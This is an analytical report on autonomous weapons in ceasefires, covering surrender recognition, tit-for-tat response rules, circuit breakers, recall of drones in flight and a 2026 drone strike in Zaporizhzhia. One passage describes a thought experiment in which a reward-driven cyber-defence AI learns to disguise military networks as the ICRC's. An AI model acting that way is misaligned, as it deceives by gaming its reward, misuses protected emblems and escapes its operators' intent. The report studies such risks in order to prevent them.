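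Sparrow considers three standards for how reliably a weapon should recognise surrender, without choosing between them: the actual performance of soldiers, the performance of soldiers who take every reasonable care, and near-perfection. He argues that people who judge weapons by their consequences should accept the first, because a machine that met it would kill no more surrendering soldiers than people do. Those who think that surrendering soldiers have a right to proper care should demand at least the second.

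### Remedies and Sparrow's replies

One remedy is for the weapon to request a person's permission to attack. Sparrow replies that it would have to do this before every attack, because if it did so only when it detected a possible surrender, it could still attack people whose surrender it had missed. It would then be useless when communications were down or time was short, the main situations in which armed forces want autonomy. It would also no longer be autonomous by the usual definition. These are disadvantages for the army using the weapon, and do not show that the remedy would fail to protect people who surrender.

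Another remedy, which the American engineer John Canning has advocated, is to restrict what the weapons attack or carry. They might attack only unmanned systems, only forces that are firing at the time, or only the enemy's weapons, or they might carry only non-lethal munitions. Sparrow thinks armies would have little reason to build weapons that could attack only other machines. He also points out that a shot aimed at a tank's gun can kill the crew and that rubber bullets sometimes kill people.

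He objects to a rule of attacking only forces that are firing because soldiers would learn to stop firing whenever a drone was near. This would be a serious limitation in a war, but it is close to ideal in a ceasefire. A drone with this rule would leave South's silent battery alone after 18:00, even if the drone had received no message.

Military units could also carry surrender beacons that transmit an agreed signal every autonomous weapon could recognise. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier, let alone militias. The weapon would also still need to recognise raised hands unless the beacon became the only valid way to surrender to it. Under that rule, a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to the weapon.

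Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and warships use flags and lights. Software might recognise these signals quite well. This restriction would rule out most attacks on infantry, especially in cities, where the need to recognise surrender is greatest.

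Sparrow also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo is on a tight leash because the person who fires it can first check that the target has not surrendered, although it may then run for as long as 40 minutes. If the target's crew surrenders during that time, Sparrow considers their deaths a tragedy and not a crime. An unmanned submarine that hunts any military ship in a wide area is on a long leash, because nobody has checked the particular ship it attacks. Sparrow says he is undecided about whether such weapons can be ethical if the chance of hitting a surrendered target is low.

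South's drone can fly for only 30 minutes, less than the torpedo's maximum run, but it is on a long leash because no one in South has seen its target. Software that restricted the drone to a small area or a few kinds of target would shorten the leash. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend both kinds of limit in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

### What software can recognise from a drone

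Public tests of whether software can recognise surrender from the air are hard to find, but some writers are still optimistic. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly incapacitated people as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its worked example, software that finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital, is at the easy end. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that weapons should recognise surrendering, wounded and unarmed people in ordinary and infrared images from drones. It also identifies a serious difficulty, since the software would have to distinguish these people from soldiers lying in ambush.

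The closest recent experiment tested software that recognises signs of injury, intended to help medics decide which casualties to treat first, with a person making the final decision. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) used a drone to film healthy cadets as they acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking and then collapsing, as well as crawling and running uninjured. The software identified the correct action 71.4% of the time from video alone. Adding body sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and movement raised accuracy to 85.7%, but the researchers had altered some of the cadets' readings to resemble those of hospital patients.

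An attacking drone would have only the video, because it wouldn't receive heart-rate data from enemy soldiers. The scores are also less precise than they look. Nearly all are whole sevenths (71.4% is five out of seven), which suggests that the test set was tiny and that one more mistake could have lowered a score by 14 points. The system recognised running and collapsing well but confused arm and head injuries. That confusion might not matter for a weapon that has to spare both groups, but one version of the software mistook an arm injury for a collapse, and real wounded soldiers may not behave like actors.

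Gestures can easily overlap. The software's main cue for a head injury was a hand raised to the head, but in *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a set of hand signals for controlling rescue robots, pointing to the head with both hands means "come to me" and two raised hands mean "I need help". A model that learned the robot commands perfectly could still misclassify a soldier's gesture of surrender.

Far more footage is available for training software to attack than to recognise surrender. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry is opening an archive of millions of drone videos to companies that develop automated targeting. The videos show drivers swerving and soldiers leaping from trenches as drones approach. Researchers could perhaps use the archive to study surrender, although that is not its announced purpose and they would need to find and label the surrenders.

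People also make mistakes when they judge what they see on a screen. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 Australian trainee officers to decide whether to shoot people who produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainees were right 77.6% of the time with clear video and 69.4% of the time with dark, blurred video. Labels imitating those of an AI system made no significant difference, whether they were correct or not. Most of the mistakes came in clips with an unusually shaped camera. The tasks were different, so these results can't be compared with the 71.4% for injuries. They are still a reason not to assume that a person watching a drone's video will always recognise surrender.

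### Retreating forces in Libya

The best-known report of autonomous weapons attacking people who were leaving a battle comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had then hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

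The extracts from the panel's report that Rešlová reprints do not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in any particular attack. People can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, and the panel's wording covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted in The Verge, thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said that nobody outside necessarily knew.

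The panel also does not establish that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems, although The Verge applied it to his forces generally. Artillery was also firing in the same battle.

The extracts do not mention soldiers trying to surrender, and the parties did not sign their ceasefire until October 2020, so Libya is not a known case of a machine attacking soldiers who were trying to surrender or continuing to attack after a truce. Soldiers who retreat without surrendering are usually lawful targets, so the attacks could have been lawful even if the drones were fully autonomous. But if the Kargu-2s operated without a link, no operator could have called them off, and a retreating soldier who decided to surrender would have depended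 entirely on whether their software could recognise it.

### False surrender, feigned withdrawal and imitation

Fighters sometimes fake surrender in order to attack. Jasutis and colleagues describe at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003 in which Iraqis pretended to surrender and then fired on US Marines. They also describe how Islamic State fighters in Mosul in 2017 pretended to surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack.

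Apparent treachery can be the result of confusion. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentinian soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept their surrender and were shot dead. The incident is disputed, but one group of Argentinians may have been trying to surrender while another, unaware of the flag, went on firing. Software that treated both groups as one unit might record this as perfidy and ignore the next white flag.

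A drone usually can't take prisoners, so soldiers could surrender when it arrived and start fighting again when it left. Sparrow notes that they would be entitled to rejoin the war if no troops came to take them prisoner within a reasonable time. If soldiers did this, their opponents might start to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick.

A feigned withdrawal is different because a retreating unit has not promised anything. North's best protection is to keep watching. It can hold fire while South's column drives away and still detect the column if it turns back, as long as North has kept its own defences in place.

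Software could learn to deceive without being ordered to. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese imagine a cyber-defence program that learns by trial and error and is rewarded for reducing successful attacks. It might learn from past data that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone. If it could also create decoys, it might then disguise the military network as the ICRC's.

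This is a thought experiment, but each step is plausible. The program would not need a concept of treachery if it were rewarded for fewer attacks and free to choose a disguise. Kwik and Wiese argue that the disguise would be unlawful even if no operator had intended or foreseen it. They suggest training the program further not to use certain names, signs and addresses, and using digital emblems with certificates that other systems can check. The ICRC has developed such an emblem, which was tested in a NATO cyber-defence centre's exercise. A similar certificate could help a weapon recognise a relief convoy, but not a soldier raising his hands to surrender.

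### Whether to trust, ignore or check a signal

Armies that have faced false surrenders have sometimes stopped trusting real ones. After ambushes in Iraq, American soldiers became much more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not follow the expected procedure, according to Jasutis and colleagues. Sri Lankan soldiers shot Tamil Tigers on sight. In 2001 the head of their army said that the Tigers often hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners.

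Programming a drone to ignore surrender would make this reaction permanent. If one surrender in 20 was false, the drone would attack 19 groups that had really surrendered for each group that was pretending. Soldiers who learned that surrender was useless would also have a strong reason to keep fighting.

The case for ignoring signals of surrender is weaker for a drone than for soldiers like those who walked forward at Goose Green, because a drone that waits risks only itself, unless the people below are about to fire on soldiers nearby. The drone also can't wait indefinitely, because its battery will run down. But any new hostile act would end the people's protection from attack, and the operator could then respond.

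A person can also test a surrender by giving an instruction and seeing whether the opponent follows it. In Mosul, Iraqi troops told the fighters to come forward in small groups, and the fighters refused. In an instructional video quoted by Vulners, the Ukrainian army tells Russian soldiers to make eye contact with a drone and raise their arms. The drone moves up and down to acknowledge them, then leads them towards Ukrainian troops at walking pace. If it has to leave because its battery is low, the soldiers should wait there for another. Their response to each step gives the people watching much better evidence of surrender than raised hands alone.

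A human should therefore judge whether a signal of surrender is genuine, rather than the weapon ignoring all such signals. Software can help by suspending an attack and alerting an operator whenever it detects a possible surrender, even if most of these alerts are false. It will miss some surrenders, so a person should also approve each attack on people. A drone with no link to such a person, like South's, would be safer if it couldn't attack people at all.

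## Response rules that limit retaliation

North's officers may need hours to work out whether South has stopped fighting, but their battery could fire back within seconds. The harm a wrong guess does in the meantime depends on the battery's response rule. Engineers can write that rule so that one mistaken strike leads to only a short exchange of fire, or none, even if nobody knows what South intends.

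### The five settings of a response rule

A response rule has five settings, which an army can adjust separately. The table shows example values that North might choose when the ceasefire starts if its generals insist on keeping some automatic counter-fire.

| Setting | What it controls | North's air defences | North's counter-fire battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that allows a response | An armed drone, shell or missile inside North's airspace | Shells landing in North that two separate radars have tracked |
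| Strength | The most force a response may use | Two interceptors for each incoming weapon | Half the number of shells received, and never more than six |
| Delay | The wait between the trigger and the response | None | Ten minutes |
| Target set | What the response may hit | The incoming weapon | The gun that fired, if it is away from houses |
| Number of responses | How often the system may respond before a human must decide | No limit while weapons are arriving | One |

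The order that North's lawyers drafted requires an officer to approve every shot across the border, which sets the last number for the battery to zero.

A loose setting can cancel the benefit of a strict one. If any object crossing the border can trigger North's battery, a ten-minute delay only means that North shells South ten minutes after a stray drone crosses.

*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies games in which players can revise their moves until a deadline, and uses a setting from 0 to 1 for how strongly a player retaliates. At 0, the player ignores every attack. At 1, the player responds to a single attack, even an accidental one, by retaliating until the deadline, which leaves both sides worse off and unable to restore cooperation. An order that declares an opponent hostile and never expires is close to a setting of 1.

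### Interception and fire at the launcher

North can respond to an incoming shell by intercepting it or by shelling the gun that fired it. Armed forces automate interception much more readily than return fire. American policy, for example, exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

One reason is that an interceptor launched ten seconds late is useless, whereas a gun that has fired may still be in place several minutes later. Mistaken interceptions also tend to do less harm. If North's software confuses a large bird with a drone, North wastes an interceptor, but if its battery shells a village because of a radar fault, people die and South has an attack to respond to. Interception is still dangerous near civilian aircraft, as the Vincennes case showed.

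The same choice arises in cyber defence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing, according to a 2014 leak. MonsterMind would automatically detect and block attacks on American infrastructure, and it was suggested that it might later retaliate without human involvement.

A radar that guides interceptors can often locate the attacker's launcher too. An army that wants to automate only interception therefore has to deliberately separate it from return fire, for example by giving the battery a separate circuit for return fire that an officer must unlock.

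Interception alone has limits. North will run out of interceptors in a long bombardment, and officers who wait may lose their chance to hit a mobile gun, which can drive away within minutes of firing.

### Tit-for-tat and one mistake

Researchers have studied tit-for-tat more than any other response rule for attacking the other side. They usually study it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate (here, hold fire) or defect (attack). Each player scores 3 if both hold fire and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 5 and the victim scores 0. Attacking always scores more within a single round, but two players who keep holding fire do better than two who keep attacking.

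A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, which for a weapon means holding fire, and then copies the opponent's previous move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of the second tournament's 63 entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs.

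Those programs always carried out the move they had chosen. Suppose North and South both play tit-for-tat and South attacks by mistake in round 10. In round 11, North copies the attack, while South copies North's earlier restraint and holds fire. In round 12 they swap roles, and they keep taking turns attacking until another mistake breaks the pattern. Each side averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although both have followed the rule correctly since the mistake.

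Another mistake may restore peace, or it may leave both sides attacking in every round. If mistakes keep happening, even rarely, two tit-for-tat players will attack about half the time in the long run and average 2.25 points per round. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also found that unintended errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity.

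### Forgiving some attacks

A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes holds fire after an attack, with a preset probability. Grim (1996) lists versions that forgive one attack in ten and one attack in three. One in three is the classic figure for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because if a player forgave more often, an opponent would gain from attacking deliberately.

To see why, suppose that South attacks once and then goes back to holding fire. South gains 2 points from the attack, scoring 5 instead of 3. If North retaliates in the next round, South loses 3 points, scoring 0 instead of 3. When North forgives with probability *g*, South's expected loss is 3 × (1 − *g*), so the attack does not pay as long as

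3 × (1 − *g*) ≥ 2, which means *g* ≤ 1/3

South could also attack in every round and average 5*g* + (1 − *g*) points. That average exceeds 3 only if *g* is above 1/2, so the stricter limit of 1/3 still applies.

If both sides forgive one attack in three, each attack leads to a retaliation with probability 2/3. The expected number of retaliations after one mistaken strike is therefore

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2

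In a third of cases nobody retaliates, but in 13% there are at least five retaliations. If North is generous but South always retaliates, the average rises to four retaliations. The chain still ends, so one side can stop it alone.

Forgiveness also affects whether an exchange of fire grows. A battery that returns 1.2 times the fire it receives, but responds only two times in three, returns 0.8 times as much on average. If both batteries did this, the expected force would shrink with each response. An exchange could still grow if, by chance, the batteries responded several times in a row before one held its fire.

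### Accepting retaliation after one's own mistake

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who attacks by accident accepts one retaliation without answering it, and then both sides hold fire again. A deliberate attacker gains nothing from this rule, because the victim always retaliates.

Contrition works only if the player knows about its own mistake. South's officers have had no contact with their drone since 17:50 and do not know that it has crossed the border. But they know when they launched it and that it can fly for 30 minutes. They could program their battery to treat any fire from North before about 18:25 as a possible response to the drone, and to hold fire until an officer has checked. This would not help if North's radar had mistaken a flock of birds for a drone, because South would have no mistake to acknowledge.

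A third approach, known as Pavlov, is to repeat the last move if it scored well and change it if it scored badly. Two Pavlov players recover quickly from one mistake. Both attack in the next round, score only 1 each, and go back to holding fire. However, a Pavlov player whose accidental attack goes unanswered scores 5 and so keeps attacking, which makes the rule poorly suited to a ceasefire.

### Tournaments with errors

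Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these three approaches. "Noise" here means random errors in carrying out a move. They tested the rules against all 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament with an error rate of 1%, according to Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. At that rate, two players would make about three errors between them in a 150-round match.

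Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players whose rules didn't allow for errors. When the other players had adapted to errors, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, restoring cooperation quickly without letting others exploit it. Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust. For the border, these results suggest that North should be generous while it knows nothing about South's rule, and contrite if the two armies have agreed to design for accidents.

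More recent results are less encouraging for generosity. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to the old tournament, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost first place. One entry that beat it, by Otto Borufsen, adds steps to tit-for-tat for breaking out of alternating attacks. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems random or very aggressive, and if so it stops cooperating. The new winner cooperated only 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the original entrants would probably have allowed for errors if the rules had included them.

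A high score in a tournament is also a poor guide to what will preserve a ceasefire. Hutter points out that the score depends on which opponents take part, and that a single tournament gives them no chance to study a rule and adjust to it. He proposes two further requirements, that two copies of a rule should soon return to cooperation after an error and that an opponent who understands the rule should do best by cooperating. Both requirements matter on the border, where the two armies may well buy similar software and will study each other's behaviour.

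### Axelrod's advice for cyber conflict

In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) applied some of these ideas to states. If a conflict has escalated through tit-for-tat moves, he recommends answering the latest one with a "somewhat less intense response". He calls this generous tit-for-tat, although here generosity means a weaker reply rather than a chance of not replying. A battery can weaken its replies, sometimes withhold them, or do both.

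He also advises a state to say clearly that it intends to de-escalate. In 1962 the Soviet Union could see American forces preparing to invade Cuba, so it could also see them stand down. A state that lowers its readiness for cyberattacks makes no visible change, and neither does one that adopts a response rule. South cannot see that North has halved its battery's maximum strength. If South fires ten shells and receives five, its officers may conclude that North is short of ammunition, unless North has told them about the limit.

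Third parties may want the fighting to continue. Axelrod gives the example of armed groups that undermined the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization in the 1990s, and he thinks the danger is greater in cyber conflict because victims often cannot tell who attacked them. On the border, a militia with one mortar could fire from South's side and trigger North's battery. South would come under fire for an attack its government did not order and may not know about. Axelrod therefore says a state has to be able to restrain its allies, proxies and "patriotic hackers" as well as its own forces.

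People in a conflict also tend to read unclear evidence as further hostility. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, the US government reported another attack based on ambiguous signals. The second attack probably never happened, but President Johnson used it to win support for escalating the war. A trigger that requires detection by two separate radars offers some protection against this kind of mistake.

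A government may sometimes prefer not to respond to an attack. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria had no good way to retaliate without risking a much larger conflict, and it did not acknowledge the attack. Automatic counter-fire removes the option of not responding, because it hits the attacker before ministers know what happened.

Axelrod supports his advice with historical cases and the tournament results, not with tests on real cyber conflicts. His advice to reply with less than one received makes sense because smaller replies can slow or stop an escalation spiral. Announcing this policy helps only if the opponent believes the announcement.

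### Osgood's graduated reductions

All these rules take effect after an attack. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, a way for one side to reduce tension when nobody has just attacked. One government announces a series of small concessions, none large enough to leave the country defenceless, and carries out the first on schedule whether or not the opponent has promised anything in return. It invites the opponent to match each step but does not require it. If the opponent matches a step, the next one can be larger. If the opponent takes advantage, the government responds at about the same level and then returns to its plan.

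The usual example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union responded with conciliatory steps, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The case fits Osgood's method but is weak evidence that the method caused the result. The American and Soviet governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both.

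On the border, North could announce at 19:00 that its battery's maximum response would fall from six shells to three at 20:00 and to zero at midnight. Officers would have to make that decision, since it is a concession to another state, but software could carry it out exactly on time. South could not check the new setting from outside. If North also towed some guns out of range, South could confirm that with drones.

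### Four limits that software can enforce

The ideas about reciprocity can be turned into simple limits on the battery.

A limit on the strength of a response should have a relative and an absolute part. If each battery returns at most half the shells it receives, the exchange would shrink even if both overestimated the incoming fire by almost 100%. The absolute limit, here six shells, matters when the first mistake is large, because the relative limit alone would allow 100 shells in response to 200 fired by accident.

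A waiting period is useful only if someone reviews the decision to fire before it ends, so the software should alert an officer as soon as the wait begins. North's engineers also have to decide what the battery does if the officer has not answered after ten minutes. If it fires, a missed call can restart the war, but if it does not fire, the delay has become a requirement for human approval.

An hourly limit on shots guards against mistakes that the other settings don't prevent. For example, faulty software might record one volley from South as ten separate attacks and respond to each within the ceiling. With a limit of six shells an hour, the battery would stop after the sixth, however many attacks the software had recorded.

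The fourth limit is an automatic pause modelled on the trading halts of stock exchanges. American exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes similar "circuit breakers" for military AI. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If that measure rose too quickly, all autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems would pause or scale back their attacks. Reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

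Counting the shells that cross the border would be much simpler, and each army could do it by itself. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators added halts for individual shares because a market-wide halt was too blunt. North could likewise pause its guns in one valley without pausing them along the rest of the 40-kilometre border.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests a treaty because no central authority could halt both armies. North can break a loop of retaliation between the two sides without a treaty, by pausing its own battery. A treaty matters more when South is attacking on purpose, because a pause would then leave North as the only side holding its fire.

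### The border after 18:10

At 18:10 South's late drone crosses the border, and under the settings in the first table North's air defences may destroy it at once. The battery isn't triggered, because no shells have landed. If the air defences miss and the drone hits a fuel truck at 18:14, the strike doesn't trigger the battery either, and North's officers decide what to do.

The limits matter more if something else goes wrong. Suppose North's battery still fires ten shells at 18:12, as in the earlier calculation, and the limits apply to every later response.

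| Rule for responses | Shells fired in all | Time of the last shells |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the fire received, after 30 seconds | 322 after ten responses | 18:17, with the exchange still growing |
| Half the fire received, after 30 seconds | 18 | 18:13 |
| Half the fire received, after ten minutes | 18 | 18:42 |
| The same, with at most six shells an hour from each battery | 15 | 18:22 |
| No response without an officer's approval, and both officers refuse | 10 | 18:12 |

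With the ceiling, South answers ten shells with five, North answers with two and South with one. The exchange ends there because half of one shell rounds down to none. The ten-minute delay spreads the same number of shells over half an hour instead of a minute and a half. North's officers would have until 18:32 to stop the volley of two, and by then they could have telephoned South and learned about the drone. The hourly limit prevents that volley automatically, since North's battery has already fired more than six shells.

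In every row except the first, South is hit by ten shells and has to fire back fewer or none. If those shells killed 20 soldiers, South's officers might well override the software.

### Attacks just below the ceiling

An opponent who learns the limits can exploit them. If South knows that North's battery waits ten minutes and then fires back half as many shells as it received, South can fire four shells every evening, expect two in return and move its guns during the wait.

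One reply is that the limits apply only to the machine. North's officers can always order a stronger response, so South cannot be sure that small attacks will draw only a limited one. North could also announce that it has a ceiling without giving the number, although South would then find it harder to tell restraint from weakness.

A more precise reply is to forgive only as many attacks as accidents could explain. Hutter designed such a rule, called Longterm TFT (TFT is short for tit-for-tat). Let *N* be the number of rounds in which North has held fire, *p* the rate of accidents and *A* the number of times South has attacked anyway. After the first few rounds, North keeps holding fire as long as

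*A* < *pN* + 2 × max{1, √(*p*(1 − *p*)*N*)}

Once the number of attacks reaches that limit, North goes back to ordinary tit-for-tat. If each round is an hour and accidents happen in 1% of hours, the rule works out as follows:

| Hours in which North has held fire | Accidents expected | Most attacks North forgives | Room for deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (about 4 days) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
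| 400 (about 17 days) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 10,000 (about 14 months) | 100 | 119 | 19 |

South can still hide a few deliberate attacks among the accidents, but these attacks make up a shrinking share of the hours. In Hutter's tests, the rule did better than both generous and contrite tit-for-tat, particularly when errors were common.

The rule has two weaknesses. Hutter assumes that players know the accident rate, but North would have to estimate it from the short record of a new ceasefire. The rule also counts all attacks equally, so a shell that lands in an empty field uses up as much of the allowance as a missile that kills 30 people. North would need a separate limit for casualties, set by officers.

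### Explaining random restraint

Generous tit-for-tat, which leaves some attacks unanswered at random, is hard to defend to the people under attack. A commander would have to tell a dead soldier's family that the battery did not fire back because of a random draw in its software. Two units attacked in the same way on the same day might also see different responses.

North could replace the random draw with a fixed rule, such as responding only after two attacks in a row. This rule is easier to explain, but South would know that North would not answer its first attack. Hutter's allowance is probably easier to defend than either rule, because the commander can say that the army holds fire while the incidents look like accidents.

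A commander could also point out that the restraint applies only to firing at the launcher, and that the air defences still try to stop every incoming weapon. This is a good answer when interception works, but it will not satisfy soldiers in a trench that no interceptor protects.

### Delay under mass attack

If South fired every gun and launched all its remaining drones at 18:30, it could destroy North's battery before the battery's ten-minute wait was over, and the delay would have helped the attacker.

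Cancelling the delay when an attack is large enough, say 50 shells in one minute, would remedy this, but it would also remove the protection against false alarms when a mistake would do the most damage. The training tapes that once fooled an American warning system simulated a mass attack, which is what would cancel the delay. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm the attack would make such a mistake less likely, but would take some time.

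North could also help its battery survive the wait by digging in the guns, spreading them out and moving them often. This is a better remedy because it reduces the need for speed, but it costs money, and a small country may not have room to spread out its guns.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law answers a similar objection to its automatic pause, that an aggressor might reach its goals without triggering the pause. It suggests measures of escalation that also capture subtler aggression, and rules that let defenders respond proportionally. It also argues that short-term tactical defeats are worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. A large country that has lost a hilltop might accept this, but a country that could lose its capital in a day would not, and its generals would probably switch the pause off in a crisis.

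Pauses can speed up the behaviour they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a trading halt for its stock markets and suspended it within a week, after investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading closed. A commander who expected his guns to lock after the next few shells might fire early for the same reason. Leaving the exact threshold unannounced would reduce this temptation but make it harder to agree on the pause with an opponent.

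### Payoffs in a game and in a war

The figure of one in three depends entirely on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the reward for attacking alone rose from 5 to 5.5, a player could safely forgive at most one attack in six. If it rose to 6, the player could safely forgive none. Nobody can say whether a surprise attack on a radar is worth 5 points or 6, and the two governments might value it very differently.

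The game also leaves out much of what makes war dangerous. Its players never die or run out of weapons, and every round is worth the same. A country that loses its air defences in the first round may be unable to retaliate in the second. In the tournaments with errors, both players saw which move was actually made, whereas North and South could disagree for days about who fired first.

The numbers are only an illustration. Engineers could reasonably set the probability from military exercises, but an army's own officers play the enemy in those exercises, and they may misjudge how much South's government would value a successful surprise.

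The case against strict tit-for-tat is stronger. A player who copies the opponent's last move ignores the payoffs, so one mistake leads to the same alternating attacks whatever the payoffs are. North's engineers can therefore be fairly confident that a battery that answers every attack in kind will prolong an accident, but they have much less reason to trust any particular figure for how often it should hold its fire.

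## Withdrawing and restoring permission to fire

North's battery, like every other weapon on the border, will keep its wartime response rule after 18:00 unless somebody replaces it. Each weapon has a permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. When the ceasefire starts, both armies have to shrink that set for all their weapons, including those already in the air. They may need to enlarge it again if the ceasefire fails, and a mistake then could restart the war.

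### How a stop order reaches a weapon in flight

A stop order passes through many hands before it reaches a drone:

1. The government agrees to a ceasefire, and the defence ministry issues an order with a start time and an area.
2. Each level of headquarters checks the order and passes it down.
3. The unit that launched the drone looks up which of its weapons are still active.
4. A transmitter sends a coded command, perhaps through a relay.
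5. The drone's receiver picks up the command, and its software checks that the command is genuine.
6. The software removes the permission to attack, and the drone returns, lands or disarms itself. If it has a transmitter, it confirms.

An order withdrawing permission to fire most commonly fails because it arrives too late. Suppose South's ministry issues the order at 17:43, and four headquarters in turn each take three minutes to check it and pass it on. The officers at the launch site receive it at 17:55, five minutes after their drone took off. The ministry could save most of those 12 minutes by broadcasting directly to every weapon, but then a single stolen code or mistaken official could disarm the whole army.

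Jamming can block the last step. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Suppose a jammer blocks 80% of transmissions at random, and South sends a stop order ten times to each of 20 drones. Each drone has an 89% chance of receiving the order at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but the chance that all 20 receive it is only about 10%. On average, about two drones would miss the order and keep searching for targets. The jammers might belong to North, which switched them on to protect itself from the drones South is now trying to recall. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, so a stop order could still reach them.

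Headquarters also has to know which weapons are in the air. If a shell destroys the launch unit's computer at 17:52, headquarters may have no record of the drone. A second site should therefore log each weapon's launch time, search area, endurance and radio address, and officers should compare the log with the confirmations they receive. If South has launched 20 drones, seen 12 explode and received seven confirmations, one is unaccounted for.

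An enemy may also try to send fake stop orders. Digital signatures offer good protection because the drone stores only the key that checks orders. An enemy who captures the drone doesn't get the separate key needed to sign them. Each order also needs a serial number or timestamp, or an enemy could record a genuine stop order during one ceasefire and replay it in the next battle.

During a ceasefire, a forged order to resume fire is more dangerous than a forged order to stop, so South could reasonably let any one of several officers send a stop order but require two officers, with separate keys, to restore permission.

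### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

None of this helps if the weapon has no receiver. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six Molniya drones, small fixed-wing aircraft carrying explosives, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. Most public information about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

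As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

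Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian experts believe no one was controlling the drones. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of them was transmitting. The missing antennas are the stronger evidence, because a drone can receive orders without transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers that were not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept a drone on course and the code that listed the kinds of object it had learned to attack.

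Meduza reports that one of these computers was in the drone that struck the city, whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions only computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two wrecked drones, but Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its products, which supports the account of the hardware, but the account of what the software did depends on investigators from one side of the war.

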